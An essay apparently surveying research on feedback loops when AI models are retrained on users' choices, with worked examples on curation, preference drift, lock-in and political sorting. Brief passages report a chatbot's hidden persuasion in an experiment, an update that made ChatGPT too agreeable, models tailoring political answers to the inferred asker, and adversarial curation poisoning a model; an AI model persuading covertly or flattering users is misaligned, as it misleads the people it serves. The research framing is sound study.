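A third survey of the same people can separate noise from real change. If nobody changes their mind and each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, any two surveys differ for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of members, however far apart they are. Suppose instead that every answer is correct, but each member has an 18% chance of switching sides every month. Surveys one month apart again differ for 18% of members, but surveys two months apart differ for 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 30%, because real changes accumulate.

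Three equally spaced surveys are enough to estimate the rates of both noise and real preference change, as long as the rates stay constant and the errors are independent. In practice, errors may be related because a bad mood affects two surveys in the same week or because people repeat an answer they remember giving. Longer gaps between surveys reduce both problems but allow more time for real change.

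### Finding the change that a decision caused

Even a real change in preferences may not have been caused by the decision. Tomašev and colleagues' model has four sources of change in a person's values: random exploration, other people, the AI assistant and experience of the wider world. Surveys of a single group measure only the combined effect of all four.

Random assignment can isolate one source of change in survey answers. Both groups make mistakes on surveys and hear the same news, so any difference between their averages beyond chance comes from the treatment. Velez and colleagues could also check their method for false effects. Two of their groups had received the same treatment until the final conversation, and their attitudes differed by 0.009 SD, well within the margin of error.

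Both of those groups used a chatbot, so the comparison measures the effect of the hidden persuasion, not of using AI. Measuring the effect of using AI would require a control group that does not use it, which is difficult if its members use AI at work. Users may also pass on what they have learned to people in the control group, and the difference between the groups would then understate the effect. Assigning whole workplaces or towns at random would reduce this problem but require many more participants.

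Because a club can't hide the result of its own vote from half its members, a researcher could instead study many clubs whose votes were tied and settled by a coin toss. Clubs where *a* won would be similar on average to clubs where *b* won, so a later difference in preferences would be due to the result. This would show how people respond to close votes but not to landslides, and losing by a coin toss may feel different from losing to a majority.

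### How precise a transition model could be

With three options, a transition model needs probabilities for 18 combinations of a voter's ranking and the winner. Velez and colleagues' final comparison of hidden persuasion used 2,566 people. A sample of that size, spread evenly, would put about 143 people in each combination.

In the two-state club, the best policy changed once the monthly chance of persuading *a*'s supporters passed 5.6%. If the true chance were 5.6%, a sample of 143 would give a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the estimate could easily fall on the wrong side of that threshold. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,000 people per combination, or 36,000 in all. These figures assume perfectly accurate answers and voters who all share one type.

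Errors also accumulate over rounds. Suppose each round lasts eight weeks and shifts a yes/no vote as much as the hidden persuasion did, by an estimated 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7). If a share r of the accumulated shift survives from one round to the next, the total after ten rounds is the one-round effect times (1 − r¹⁰)/(1 − r), or times ten if nothing fades.

| Share surviving each round | Low end | Estimate | High end |
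| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | −2.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 90% | −10.4 | 6.5 | 24.1 |
| 100% | −16 | 10 | 37 |

The first row uses the rate at which the social media effect faded, with 60% remaining after three weeks. At the same proportional rate, 26% would remain after eight weeks. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over eight weeks, which fits rapid fading, but the effect was so small that the surveys might have missed a slow build-up. A larger sample would narrow the range in each row, but only surveys that follow people for longer can show which row is closest to the truth.

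## Repeated AI retraining when users' preferences stay fixed

Retraining AI systems on people's choices could narrow what the systems produce, even if the systems never changed what anybody wanted. People compare a model's outputs, developers train the next model on the ones people picked, and people then compare the new model's outputs. Each round works like a vote that determines the options in the next vote. Unlike Wei and colleagues' model, the models below hold people's preferences fixed and let only the options change.

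### People's choices as votes on the next menu

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic model. One of its examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, which later models can train on.

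In each round, a person sees K outputs drawn at random from the current model and picks one. Every output x has a fixed reward, r(x), which measures how much people like it. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the chance of picking an output is proportional to exp(r(x)), or e raised to the power of its reward. The next model then reproduces exactly the mix of outputs that people picked, so

new share of x = old share of x × H(x)

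Here the curation weight H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 other outputs from the current model. An output becomes more likely after retraining if its weight is above 1.

Suppose a model produces output A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and that exp(r) is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. People then choose A over C four times out of five. If they compare two outputs at a time, the weight of A is

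H(A) = 2 × (0.2 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 4/6 + 0.5 × 4/5) = 1.4

and its share rises to 28%. As K grows, a round comes closer to multiplying each share by exp(r) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Output | Start | Pairs, round 1 | Pairs, round 2 | Very large sets, round 1 | Very large sets, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 28% | 38% | 42% | 65% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 24% |
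| C | 50% | 39% | 28% | 26% | 10% |

Although nobody's opinion of B changes, with very large sets it gains in the first round, when it competes mostly with C, and loses in the second, once A has become common.

Ferbach and colleagues connect this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting chatbots to people's preferences. RLHF raises a model's average reward but penalizes it for moving away from the original model. With very large choice sets, t rounds of curation give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t, so each extra round weakens the penalty. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same relative proportions as in the original model.

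They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to "airplane", the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, the class proportions also became increasingly unequal, although this reward was not tied to a particular class. Mixing in two real photographs for every curated image kept the proportions roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

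In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the model to account for people who disagree and make inconsistent choices. They prove that the process settles even without real data, but that tiny changes in the rewards can completely change where it settles. For example, two outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original shares forever, but if one's reward is just 0.01 higher, it eventually replaces the other.

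A fixed source of other data, such as real photographs, prevents this if it makes up a large enough part of every training set. When users choose among K options, Zhao and colleagues' theorem guarantees stability only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the data, which is less than a quarter for Midjourney's four images. The process may also be stable above that level.

### What one round measures

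*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats a single round of training on human feedback as an election. Developers usually fit a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. If the developers had unlimited comparisons and the program could score every answer separately, its scores would rank the answers by Borda score, which here is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative.

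The curation weight for pairs is exactly twice this score, so each round of retraining is a Borda count on the current menu. Repeating the count can still change the winner. Suppose a model suggests outings *a*, *b* and *c* equally often to the club where three members rank them abc and two rank them bca. For each comparison, a random member sees two random suggestions and picks the one they prefer.

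| Round | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 33% | 38% | 47% | 52% | 79% |
| *b* | 33% | 42% | 48% | 46% | 21% |
| *c* | 33% | 20% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

Option *b*, the Borda winner, gains most at first because all five members prefer it to *c*. As *c* disappears, *b*'s advantage over it matters less, and *a* beats *b* 3–2. A Condorcet winner always has a weight above 1 until it has replaced all the other options, so *a* ends up as the only suggestion. If the majorities form a cycle instead, as with the rankings abc, bca and cab, the shares swing more and more widely unless they start equal.

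Single-round analysis therefore explains what each round counts, but it can predict the wrong long-run winner. It also identifies errors that repetition can magnify. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can score an answer above one that everyone prefers to it, if the model's scores must be weighted sums of fixed features. Suppose such a model picks from very large choice sets and gives the worse answer a reward 0.1 higher. After 30 rounds, the worse answer becomes 20 times as common relative to the better one.

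Near-copies are another problem. In the club, adding paraphrases of *c* to the menu raises *b*'s Borda score more than *a*'s, although no member has changed their mind. Retraining can make this worse, because a model trained on past winners tends to offer many versions of them.

### An owner and a public

Developers and users often want different things from a model. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which both sides select outputs according to fixed rewards, and they explicitly treat it as dynamic social choice. In each round, the model's owner selects outputs by the Bradley–Terry rule, and the next model trains on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs by the same rule but with its own rewards, and adds its picks to the public dataset.

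They describe three long-run results, depending on which outputs each side likes best:

- If both sides have the same favourites, only those survive.
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, only the owner's favourites survive, and among these only the ones the public likes best.

The last result would give the owner great power, but it depends on how the public's picks are used. Suppose choice sets are very large and both selections shape the next model. Each round then multiplies an output's share by exp(owner's reward) × exp(public's reward) = exp(owner's reward + public's reward). The output with the highest sum takes over, even if it is neither side's favourite.

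Take three outputs that start out equally common.

| Output | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum | Share after 10 rounds, owner's picks only | Share after 10 rounds, both sides' picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 88% | 0.2% |
| Public's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 12% | 99.5% |

The two sides share no favourites, so by the theorem the owner's favourite will win. If both sides' picks count, the compromise wins instead, even when people compare only two outputs at a time. In that case, it gains at least 24% a round on either favourite.

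The equations in *The Alignment Game* define the next model from the owner's selection alone, without the public's picks. They assume that the dataset the owner selects from has about the same mix as the current model's output. This explains why the owner's favourites win, but it gives the public no way to choose among them. The results that Falahati and colleagues report require the public's picks to have just enough influence to break ties among those favourites.

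| Influence of the public's picks | Overlapping favourites | No shared favourites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All the owner's favourites survive | All the owner's favourites survive |
| Enough to break ties | The shared favourites survive | The public's choice among the owner's favourites survives |
| As much as the owner's | The shared favourites survive | The outputs with the highest sum survive |

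Between these cases, the result depends on how much the public's rewards count relative to the owner's. If they count w times as much, the owner's favourite scores 1 and the compromise scores 0.8 + 0.8w, so the owner's favourite wins only if w is below 1/4.

Falahati (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, concludes that the order in which the two sides select is critical. But with very large choice sets and equal influence, the order makes no difference, because multiplying by the two factors in either order gives the same product. The owner's advantage would then have to come from more influence over the training data.

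### Two experiments

Falahati and colleagues tested their theory with points on a plane. The owner and the public each wanted points inside their own circle of radius 1, and the two centres were 0, 1.5 or 3 apart. The dataset started with 1,000 scattered points. In each of 100 rounds, the owner selected 100 points, a simple statistical model trained on them and generated 200 new ones, and the public selected 50 of these to add to the dataset.

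The points gathered in the shared circle when the circles had the same centre, and in the overlap when the circles partly overlapped. Falahati and colleagues report that when the circles were separate, the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best.

Unlike in the equations, the public's picks fed back into training here, but the two sides had unequal influence. The public kept a quarter of the points it saw, while the owner kept at most a tenth and, by the end, less than 2%. The test with separate circles also offered no good compromise. The two rewards added up to −2 halfway between the circles, while the highest possible sum, −1, occurred at the point on each circle's edge nearest the other circle. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a compromise that both sides liked would beat the owner's favourite.

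The other experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and defined preferences by the number of words in a response. The owner selected 1,000 of 10,000 sentences, the model trained on them and generated 2,000 responses, and the public selected 1,000 of those. When both sides wanted exactly four words, the model's responses reached that length within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges overlapped, responses settled at about three or four words.

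When the ranges did not overlap, the average first moved towards the owner's range and then settled at around four words. This result is unclear because the paper gives two different ranges for the owner. The text gives one to three words for the owner and five to six for the public, so four words would be a compromise outside both ranges. A figure caption gives the owner's range as three to four, so four words would be the length in the owner's range closest to what the public wants. The result could therefore support either the theorem or the sum of the rewards.

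### Coverage, equal influence and the starting point

Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. If the two sides' favourites differ, they state, no repeated Bradley–Terry curation can meet all three of these conditions:

- Coverage: outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a positive share.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two sides' rewards doesn't change the result.
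- Independence from the starting point: any original model that can produce every output leads to the same result.

The example with three outputs shows the conflict when both sides' picks count equally. Without the compromise, the two favourites tie, so a model that starts with a 70–30 split between them keeps that split forever. This gives coverage and symmetric influence, but the result depends on the starting point. With the compromise, the starting point no longer matters, but both favourites disappear.

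The theorem doesn't hold for every kind of repeated Bradley–Terry curation. In a follow-up, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) don't apply the owner's and the public's rewards in turn. They choose between them at random for each selection, using the owner's with probability q and the public's with probability 1 − q. They prove that if the two sides' favourites are far enough apart and the shares of all other outputs shrink, the owner's favourites end up with a share close to q and the public's with a share close to 1 − q.

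With very large choice sets, each round of this process raises the following product until it reaches its maximum:

(average of exp(owner's reward))^q × (average of exp(public's reward))^(1 − q)

For q = 1/2, it is enough to compare the product of the two averages. In the example, this product is 3.5 for an even split between the two favourites and 5.0 for the compromise, so the compromise takes over. If both sides choose more consistently, as if all rewards were four times as large, the product is 773 for the even split and 602 for the compromise. The model then ends up producing each favourite half the time, from any starting mix that contains all three outputs. This meets all three conditions, so the impossibility theorem can't apply to random alternation.

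More consistent selection makes both sides worse off here. By their original rewards, each side gets 0.8 from the compromise but averages only 0.5 from the even split. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports a related result, that when several models influence one another's training, stronger curation doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to people's preferences.

The follow-up also includes image experiments, whose results only partly match the theory. It measures variety by entropy, which is zero if a model produces only one of the ten classes and 2.3 if it produces all ten equally. Entropy was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally frequent ones and 1.69 with five. But when one of two preferences applied 30% of the time and the other 70%, entropy was only 0.04. A 30–70 split between two classes would give 0.61, so the less frequent preference had almost no lasting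 effect.

### Who gains by misreporting

Falahati and colleagues prove in *The Alignment Game* that neither side can do better by misreporting its rewards. This is correct if the public only breaks ties among the owner's favourites, because the owner already gets one of them and the public gets the one it likes best.

It is not correct if both sides' picks count in full, because the owner can gain by exaggerating. In the example, an honest owner gets the compromise, which it values at 0.8. If the owner instead selects as if its favourite were worth 2, the sums become 2 for the owner's favourite, 1 for the public's and 1.6 for the compromise, so the owner gets its favourite, worth 1. The public could exaggerate in response, starting the same kind of bidding war as between Bob's two selves.

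Some methods ensure that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences in a single round. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems whose decisions affect many people, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that two methods have this property. In one, the system holds a separate vote on each choice it faces and counts only which option each person prefers. In the other, called random dictatorship, it follows the preferences of one person chosen at random.

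Random alternation between the owner and the public doesn't keep this property over repeated rounds, although it looks similar. With the original rewards and q = 1/2, honesty leads to the compromise, which is worth 0.8 to the owner. If the owner instead selects as if all its rewards were three times as large, the model ends up producing the owner's favourite 30% of the time and the compromise 70%, which is worth 0.86. The owner still ranks the outputs honestly, but gains by following that ranking more consistently than its true rewards imply.

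Some curators may want to damage the model rather than get outputs they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading choices. Adding real photographs moved the model's output closer to the real data, but a limited number of them was not enough to defend against the attack.

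## Repeated AI retraining when users' preferences change with the model

If people come to like what an AI model often shows them, retraining on their choices can lock in an output they did not originally prefer. Wei and colleagues study this possibility by letting the model's output and its users' tastes change together.

### Tastes that follow the output

In the equations, each output x has a list of features, φ(x), such as how closely an image resembles each of ten classes. A matching list of weights, w, describes users' tastes, and an output's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Users again pick by the Bradley–Terry rule, but with each reward multiplied by τ, which measures how consistently they pick what they like. A share η of the next model's training data consists of users' picks, and the rest is reference data from outside the loop, such as real photographs.

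new share of x = (1 − η) × reference share of x + η × old share of x × H(x)

new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × φ̄

H(x) is the curation weight, which now depends on users' current tastes. Each round, tastes move a fraction β of the way towards φ̄, the average of the features in the new model's output.

Suppose a model produces outputs A and B, which share no features, and trains only on users' picks from very large choice sets, with τ = 1. At first, it produces A 80% of the time, although people choose B over A 55% of the time.

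| β | A's share at the start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed tastes) | 80% | 60% | 35% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 61% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 73% | 86% | over 99% |

When tastes are fixed or change slowly, people keep preferring B, and A gradually disappears. With β = 0.1, people see so much of A that they prefer it by round 4, and their picks then increase its share. The last row is a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' claim that any output with even a slight advantage in current reward eventually dominates.

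Without reference data, each output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and users' tastes match its features. This equilibrium sustains itself because users with those tastes prefer that output to any with different features. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and users always reach an output's equilibrium if that output has a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes. In the example, the proof applies to A only if A starts with a share above 87.5% and people already like it much more than B, but the table shows that a smaller lead can be enough.

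### How much outside data is enough

With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the process reaches it from any starting point. Old output and old tastes affect the next model only through the curated share η, so if η is small, each round shrinks the difference that the starting point makes. Wei and colleagues prove that this happens if

η × (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1, where L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L₂ = 2τe^(4τ)

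L₁ limits how much a change in the model's output can affect the next curated data, and L₂ does the same for a change in tastes. At τ = 1, L₁ is about 139 and L₂ is about 109. Users' picks could then make up at most 0.28% of the training data, or 0.72% if tastes were fixed.

This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. When the two outputs share no features, the choice sets are very large and the reference mix is even, solving the equations directly gives a single equilibrium for any η below 2/(2 + τ).

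| τ | Largest curated share the theorem allows | Actual limit with two outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (random picks) | 17% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 29% |

If tastes were fixed, any amount of reference data would be enough in this two-output case. The limit in the last column therefore exists only because tastes follow the output.

The experiments used τ = 5. In the main experiment, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced 10,000 images a round, and simulated users kept 5,000. With no reference data and users who initially liked airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially liked cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. With a curated share of 10%, the classes stayed close to even for both initial preferences, although this share is about a billion times the theorem's limit.

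At a curated share of 50%, airplanes levelled off at around half of the output, but this need not be the only equilibrium. For ten equally distinct classes at these settings, the equations also have equilibria in which cats, or any other class, make up 50% of the output. Such equilibria exist once the curated share passes about 43%.

The experiments are a weak test of changing tastes. With β = 0.01, tastes can move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds, and they favoured the winning class from the start. Raising β to 0.3 let the varied early output dilute the taste for airplanes, which slowed the lock-in but didn't prevent it. The equations also predict that airplanes would reach about 94% after one round rather than twenty. One likely reason is that keeping half of the images can at most double a class's share, unless users keep some images more than once.

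The text experiment with GPT-2 had similar results. Without reference data, sports rose to over 90% of the generated news within ten rounds, and adding reference data reduced the concentration. But even when GPT-2 trained only on an even mix of four topics, it didn't produce them evenly, so developers can control the training mixture more precisely than the output.

A platform can also use reference data to protect particular outputs. Whatever users pick, a class's share of the next training set is at least (1 − η) times its share of the reference data. Wei and colleagues wanted at least 8% each of frogs, horses, ships and trucks while using 67% curated data, so they made each class 24.3% of the reference data, which gives 0.33 × 24.3% = 8%. After 20 rounds, each of the four classes made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. The minimum training share holds even without a single equilibrium,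 so it is more useful in practice than the theorem. The output share still depends on how well the model reproduces its training data. In a similar GPT-2 test, the target was 15% world news, but the output reached 14%.

A single equilibrium also means that users' original preferences have no effect on the long-run result. Whoever chooses the reference data largely determines what the model produces and, if users adapt as the equations assume, what they come to like. Lock-in, by contrast, gives too much weight to early preferences or to the original model.

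### Assistants with an outdated picture of their users

Reference data that never changes can also hold people back when their circumstances change. Tomašev and colleagues analyse a similar effect in personal AI assistants, which keep a record of their users' values. Each round, a person's values V move towards three things: the values that suit current circumstances, E, the average of the person's neighbours, N, and the assistant's record, M. Leaving out random exploration, the changes are

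change in V = w(E − V) + s(N − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w, s and α are the strengths of the three pulls, with w now a single number, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures the assistant's influence on its user.

Suppose E moves at a constant speed v, and ignore the neighbours. In the long run, V and M must also move at speed v. For M this requires λ(V − M) = v, so the record is v/λ behind the user. For V it requires w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v. Substituting v/λ for V − M gives the user's lag:

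E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant lags by 0.1, or 10 rounds. An assistant with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05 raises the lag to 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, or 110 rounds. If the assistant updated its record ten times as fast, the lag would be 0.2. In this model, a stronger pull always increases the lag because the record describes only the user's past preferences.

Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 users and 60 dimensions of values. When the assistant's pull was stronger, users' values lagged further behind their circumstances and their utility was lower. Utility in the model depends on how well the values of both the user and the assistant acting for them fit the user's circumstances. After a sudden change in circumstances, recovery took longest when the pull was strong and the record updated slowly. In one run of 150 steps, users recovered quickly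 from an extreme change when α was 0.1 but stayed far behind when it was 0.5. They also kept using their assistants, because use depends on whether the assistant agrees with the user, and the values of both were out of date together.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but in their equations a single sudden change causes only a long delay. The lag is permanent only if the change continues. After a single change, at the default settings and without neighbours, a person closes half the gap in about 14 steps with no assistant, 25 with α = 0.1 and 80 with α = 0.5.

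Circumstances can also change more slowly when people's values lag behind them, for example if institutions wait for public opinion. Suppose that each round the circumstances move back by 2% of the gap between them and people's values. In the example above, this slows them from 0.01 a round to 0.0083 without the assistant and to 0.0031 with it. The user's lag with the assistant falls from 1.1 to 0.34, but only because the circumstances are changing more slowly, so a small gap between people's values and their circumstances is poor evidence that an assistant is harmless.

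Neighbours cause a different problem by pulling people's preferences away from what their circumstances favour. Suppose constant circumstances favour +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, and everyone is pulled equally towards what their own circumstances favour and towards the overall average of 0. The two groups then settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The assistants don't change this result, because their records eventually match their users' preferences.

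One proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull when its user falls behind. In simulations, this released users from their old values, but the outdated record pulled them back once the assistant's influence returned. Updating the record faster at the same time prevented this. But to use the remedy, a developer would have to know which values suit a person's circumstances. In the equations, E is the right target, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes, such as an erosion of support for human rights, are harmful. If an assistant kept pulling Bob towards his natural state, it would slow his conversion to conspiracy theories, but this protection would be measured as lag under the formula.

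### Beliefs that return as new evidence

A feedback loop can also make people too confident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements and from an AI system. The system learns from everyone's stated beliefs and reports a combined estimate. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

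Each round trip from people to the AI system and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust here is the fraction of another party's stated confidence that the listener accepts. If the number of people multiplied by the trust in each direction is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, and everyone becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4, and after five round trips the old evidence is counted about 1,000 times. With trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25, repeated evidence loses weight with each round trip, and beliefs converge on the truth.

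Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a weak condition, since 100 people reach it when trust is only 0.1 in both directions. But if the AI system averages people's beliefs, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the product equals people's trust in the AI. Lock-in then requires people to trust the system more than their own judgement. The result also concerns beliefs that can be true or false, whereas the same loop could make everyone's tastes alike without anyone being mistaken.

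In their simulations, 100 agents run by a small GPT model discussed controversial claims from Reddit. Each round, another copy of the model summarized the agents' views, and the agents updated their views in response. On all four topics, the agents ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is limited evidence about people, because the agents were copies of one model and were told how much to trust the summary.

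Qiu and colleagues also looked for a loss of diversity in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They arranged the concepts from users' messages in a tree and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

| Test | Result on the main measure |
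| --- | --- |
| Trend over time, GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time, GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Change in trend at three model updates | Downward each time |
| Effect of updates on individual heavy users | Downward, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

On other measures, the evidence for one of the three updates was mixed. The analysis of heavy users estimated declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

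The test of model updates assumes that nothing else affecting diversity changed abruptly on the same dates. Even if that is true, the test shows only that the updates affected what people wrote. A new version might answer differently or suit different tasks, and people's messages could then become less varied even if its developers used no user feedback. To show a loop, a study would also have to establish that users' earlier messages changed the new version. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early and say they don't know why diversity dropped.

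### When different people train different models

Feedback could also make AI models diverge if people with different politics choose different models. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned money. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), 89% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot and 64% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. Three quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so a bot can attract many users who don't share its politics.

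To test how such audiences would affect training, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One copy's feedback was 90% Democratic and the other's 90% Republican. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41%, 21% or 12% of the time, depending on the model family. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average. Gentler training, tested on two model families, produced pairs that differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions.

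Pooling feedback greatly reduced the difference between copies. In a smaller model, copies with separate feedback differed on 31.9% of questions. They differed on 16.9% when half of each copy's feedback came from the whole population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. The 3.8% is also a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance, which the main experiment had no control group to measure. Each of these conditions had only one run.

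Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models, each of which learned from its own audience. Small initial differences between the models attracted slightly different audiences, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. When the researchers reassigned the feedback to models at random, most of this separation disappeared. As in the club whose members resign after a vote, the users' views never changed, but the group giving feedback to each model did. An observer who saw only one model's feedback could mistake this for a change in people's preferences. No experiment has yet shown that people choose between models because of differences produced by such training.

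### Choosing how to retrain

Frequent retraining has advantages in two of these models. In the lag example, if developers replaced the assistant's record with the user's current values at fixed intervals, instead of updating it gradually, the average lag would be about 1.9 with an update every 40 rounds and 0.5 with one every 10. In the example with outputs A and B, if tastes drift 1% of the way towards the model's output each week, weekly retraining corresponds to β = 0.01, and B wins, as people originally wanted. With retraining every ten weeks, β is almost 0.1, and A wins because tastes adapt before people's choices have much effect on the model.

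But if developers use no outside data, frequent retraining also makes one output take over sooner. If the model has already influenced its users, as in Bob's case, new feedback may only confirm that influence. Developers can use the equations to predict how quickly a model will follow its users' tastes, but they still have to judge which changes it should follow.

They also have to choose whose feedback to use. Pooling feedback keeps models from drifting apart, but if 80% of it comes from one party, every model learns from that imbalance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures approval separately on each political side, and reports that the default answers of every model tested except Grok won more approval from liberals. Wei and colleagues' equations can't help with this choice because they describe all users with a single set of tastes. In these equations, a population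 split evenly between people who prefer A and people who prefer B looks the same as one in which everyone is indifferent.

A shared model may still treat groups differently. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) finds that models adapt their political answers to the person who seems to be asking. After Törnberg and colleagues trained one model on feedback labelled by party, it changed its answers to about a fifth of the test questions when told the user's party. Developers who pool feedback should therefore check how answers differ between users, as well as the average answer.

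The kind of feedback used in retraining also matters. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports that OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to agree with its users, and that the company said it would rely less on short-term feedback. None of the models discussed here distinguishes immediate reactions from considered opinions.

The most dependable guide to using outside data is the minimum share it guarantees each output in the training set, which is (1 − η) times that output's share of the reference data. This minimum holds without any estimate of τ or β. The amount of outside data needed to prevent lock-in depends on τ, which developers could estimate from how consistently people choose, but they would also need to know how distinct the outputs are. They also have to refresh the reference data so that it doesn't tie the model to the past, and exclude the model's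 own output so that the data still comes from outside the loop. The equations don't determine which outputs deserve a guaranteed share, because that is a question of values.

Developers need a comparison group to find out whether retraining changes people's preferences. They could randomly assign users to a model retrained on their picks or to one updated only with outside data. Both groups would receive new versions, so the comparison would avoid the main weakness of the WildChat study. Measuring a difference in answers to a yes/no question to within one percentage point would take about 19,000 people per group, which is feasible for a large AI company.

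The number of separate training loops matters as well as the number of users. All users of one model share its history, and when small early differences can decide which output wins, two loops under the same policy may end with very different results. Developers would need several independent loops for each policy, with different users in each, to separate the policy's effect from the effect of one output's early lead.
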